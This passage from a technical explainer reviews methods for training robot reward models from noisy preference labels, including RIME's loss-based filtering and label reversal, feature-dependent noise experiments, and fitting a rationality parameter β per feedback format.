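RIME, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, looks for individual wrong labels instead. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer that the reward model finds very unlikely may be a mistake. Each time the software updates the reward model, it does the following:

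1. It calculates the loss for every stored answer.
2. It keeps the answers whose loss is below a lower limit.
3. It reverses the answers whose loss is above an upper limit.
4. It trains on both of these groups and leaves out the answers in between.

The lower limit depends on the largest loss among the answers used in the previous update. If this was 0.1, the reward model gave each of those answers a probability of at least exp(−0.1), or 0.905. Assuming those answers were correct, wrong answers to the same questions would have had a probability of at most 0.095 and a loss of at least −ln 0.095 = 2.35. RIME starts from this limit of about 2.35 and adds a margin, which is wider early in training, to avoid discarding correct answers about unfamiliar behaviour. The upper limit is 6.9, so RIME reverses an answer only if the reward model gave it less than one chance in a thousand.

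This filter depends on a reward model that is already roughly right. RIME therefore trains the reward model, before any labels arrive, to predict the robot's bonus for exploring new states. On Walker, with 30% wrong answers, PEBBLE scored 431. Adding only the filter raised this to 457, adding only the early training raised it to 483, and adding both raised it to 741. On the button task, the full method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 22% for PEBBLE.

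A simpler filter did nearly as well on some tasks. It discarded the labels with the highest loss, up to 30% of the total, and the trained robot succeeded 74% of the time on the button task. But the 30% limit matched the true error rate, which a real project would not know.

Accurate labels are still necessary even with error detection. The next table shows RIME's results as the error rate rises, and then with twice as many labels.

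| Task and number of labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Pressing a button, 10,000 | 99.9% | 92% | 39% | 80% |

In all three tasks, training on 500, 2,000 or 10,000 labels with 10% errors worked better than training on twice as many with 30% errors. This fits the amount of information in each label. A label with a 10% chance of being wrong provides at most 0.53 bits, and one with a 30% chance provides at most 0.12, so doubling the number of labels cannot make up the difference.

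Like weighting annotators by their agreement with the crowd, RIME can wrongly treat an unusual preference as an error, and then remove or reverse the answer.

### Mistakes that depend on the clips

Cheng and colleagues reversed answers at random, but people are more likely to confuse two similar clips or overlook a small object. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with simulated mistakes of this kind. The table shows the average reward when 40% of the answers were wrong.

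| Where the mistakes fell | Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 309 | 120 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 270 | 360 |
| Pairs whose predicted scores were closest | 2 | 113 |

Mistakes on similar movements did much less harm than random mistakes on Walker. Li and colleagues explain that similar trajectories usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm to the reward model. Mistakes on the pairs with the closest predicted scores were disastrous for Cheetah, because they corrupted the answers most useful for training the reward model. RIME also cannot easily detect these mistakes, because the reward model makes no strong prediction about these pairs that a wrong answer could contradict.

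Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to detect mistakes. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. A method called SURF often did worst, possibly because it uses the reward model to label extra clips and so multiplies existing errors. A team should therefore test a filter on the kinds of mistakes its annotators make before relying on it.

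The error rate alone is a poor guide to the harm, as mistakes by vision-language models show. In a simple task where a cart has to balance a pole, a small model gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, mostly when the images were similar. The policy trained on its answers still reached an average reward of −201 (closer to zero is better), compared with −2,237 when the same proportion of mistakes was random. A larger model was wrong only 7% of the time, but its mistakes led to a reward of −158, worse than the −22 reached with random mistakes. Li and colleagues ran the larger model only once, so this reversal may be due to chance.

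### Fitting a noise level to each format

Software can also take account of mistakes without deciding which answers are wrong. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, do this by adding a number, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

A β of 0 means people choose at random, and a high β means they almost always pick the clip with more reward. Researchers often use a fixed value such as 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead ask each person to give feedback on tasks with a known reward function, and choose the β that best explains that feedback. They do this separately for each format, since someone may make fewer mistakes when comparing clips than when demonstrating a task.

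Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an annotator accidentally picks a clip that is worse by 2 points. With β = 1, the true reward function gives this answer a probability of 12%, so that function remains plausible. With β = 5, the probability falls to about 1 in 22,000, and the software may reject the true reward function because of one mistake. If β is too low, the software learns less from each correct answer, but this is usually easier to fix by collecting more answers.

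In simulations, fitting β also helped with some consistent biases. It improved learning from demonstrators who cared too much about immediate rewards or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not from those who overestimated their chances of a good outcome. Even where fitting helped, software given the exact bias often did much better. A single noise level can make the software give biased feedback less weight, but it does not show the direction of the bias.

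Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method with seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions in a grid-based game. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the software could choose between the two formats, because the software could then avoid the less reliable one.

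The benefit may be smaller for a project that collects only comparisons, because training can adjust the scale of a neural network's scores, and doubling all the scores has the same effect on the predictions as doubling β. Separate noise levels matter more when a project combines formats, or annotators of different reliability.

### Do these methods work with human mistakes?

Most tests still use simulated errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, alters 16% or 28% of its labels using faults from B-Pref. *TREND* (2025) instead uses real errors made by a vision-language model, in up to 40% of its labels. It uses three reward models that select reliable labels for one another, and a few expert demonstrations to guide the robot. This method raised the success rate on a drawer-opening task by more than 40%, but it may not work with human errors.

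Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. The students knew only that Hopper should learn to do backflips, and they gave 100 answers in an online session. Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted an expert's hand-written reward. RIME still trained Hopper to do several backflips in a row, and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

If each answer had a 40% chance of being wrong regardless of the clips, the 100 answers would contain at most 2.9 bits of information. That seems very little for learning a backflip, even with the exploration that RIME does beforehand. More likely, the students made most of their "mistakes" on pairs that hardly mattered, or judged the movement differently from the formula. The test is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour and does not show how many of the answers RIME removed or reversed were wrong.

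Yang and colleagues provide more recent evidence from human labels. Their method first learns from unlabelled recordings how actions lead to later situations. It then uses the comparisons to infer which task the annotators want and to adjust what it has learned. In simulated tests on Quadruped, performance declined only gradually as the researchers reversed up to 20% of the answers.

Yang and colleagues then used existing human comparisons of a simulated hand turning a pen, from two sets of recordings. The resulting policies scored 70 and 89 on the original reward. An earlier method scored 76 and 75 with the same kind of labels, while LiRE, the ranking method described earlier, scored only 5 and 14. They attribute LiRE's poor result to its need for clips that appear in several comparisons.

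The pen recordings come from D4RL, so staying close to the recorded behaviour may account for much of the high scores. The scores therefore do not show that these methods corrected mistakes in the human answers. Training the same policies on randomly shuffled labels would show how much the human answers contributed.
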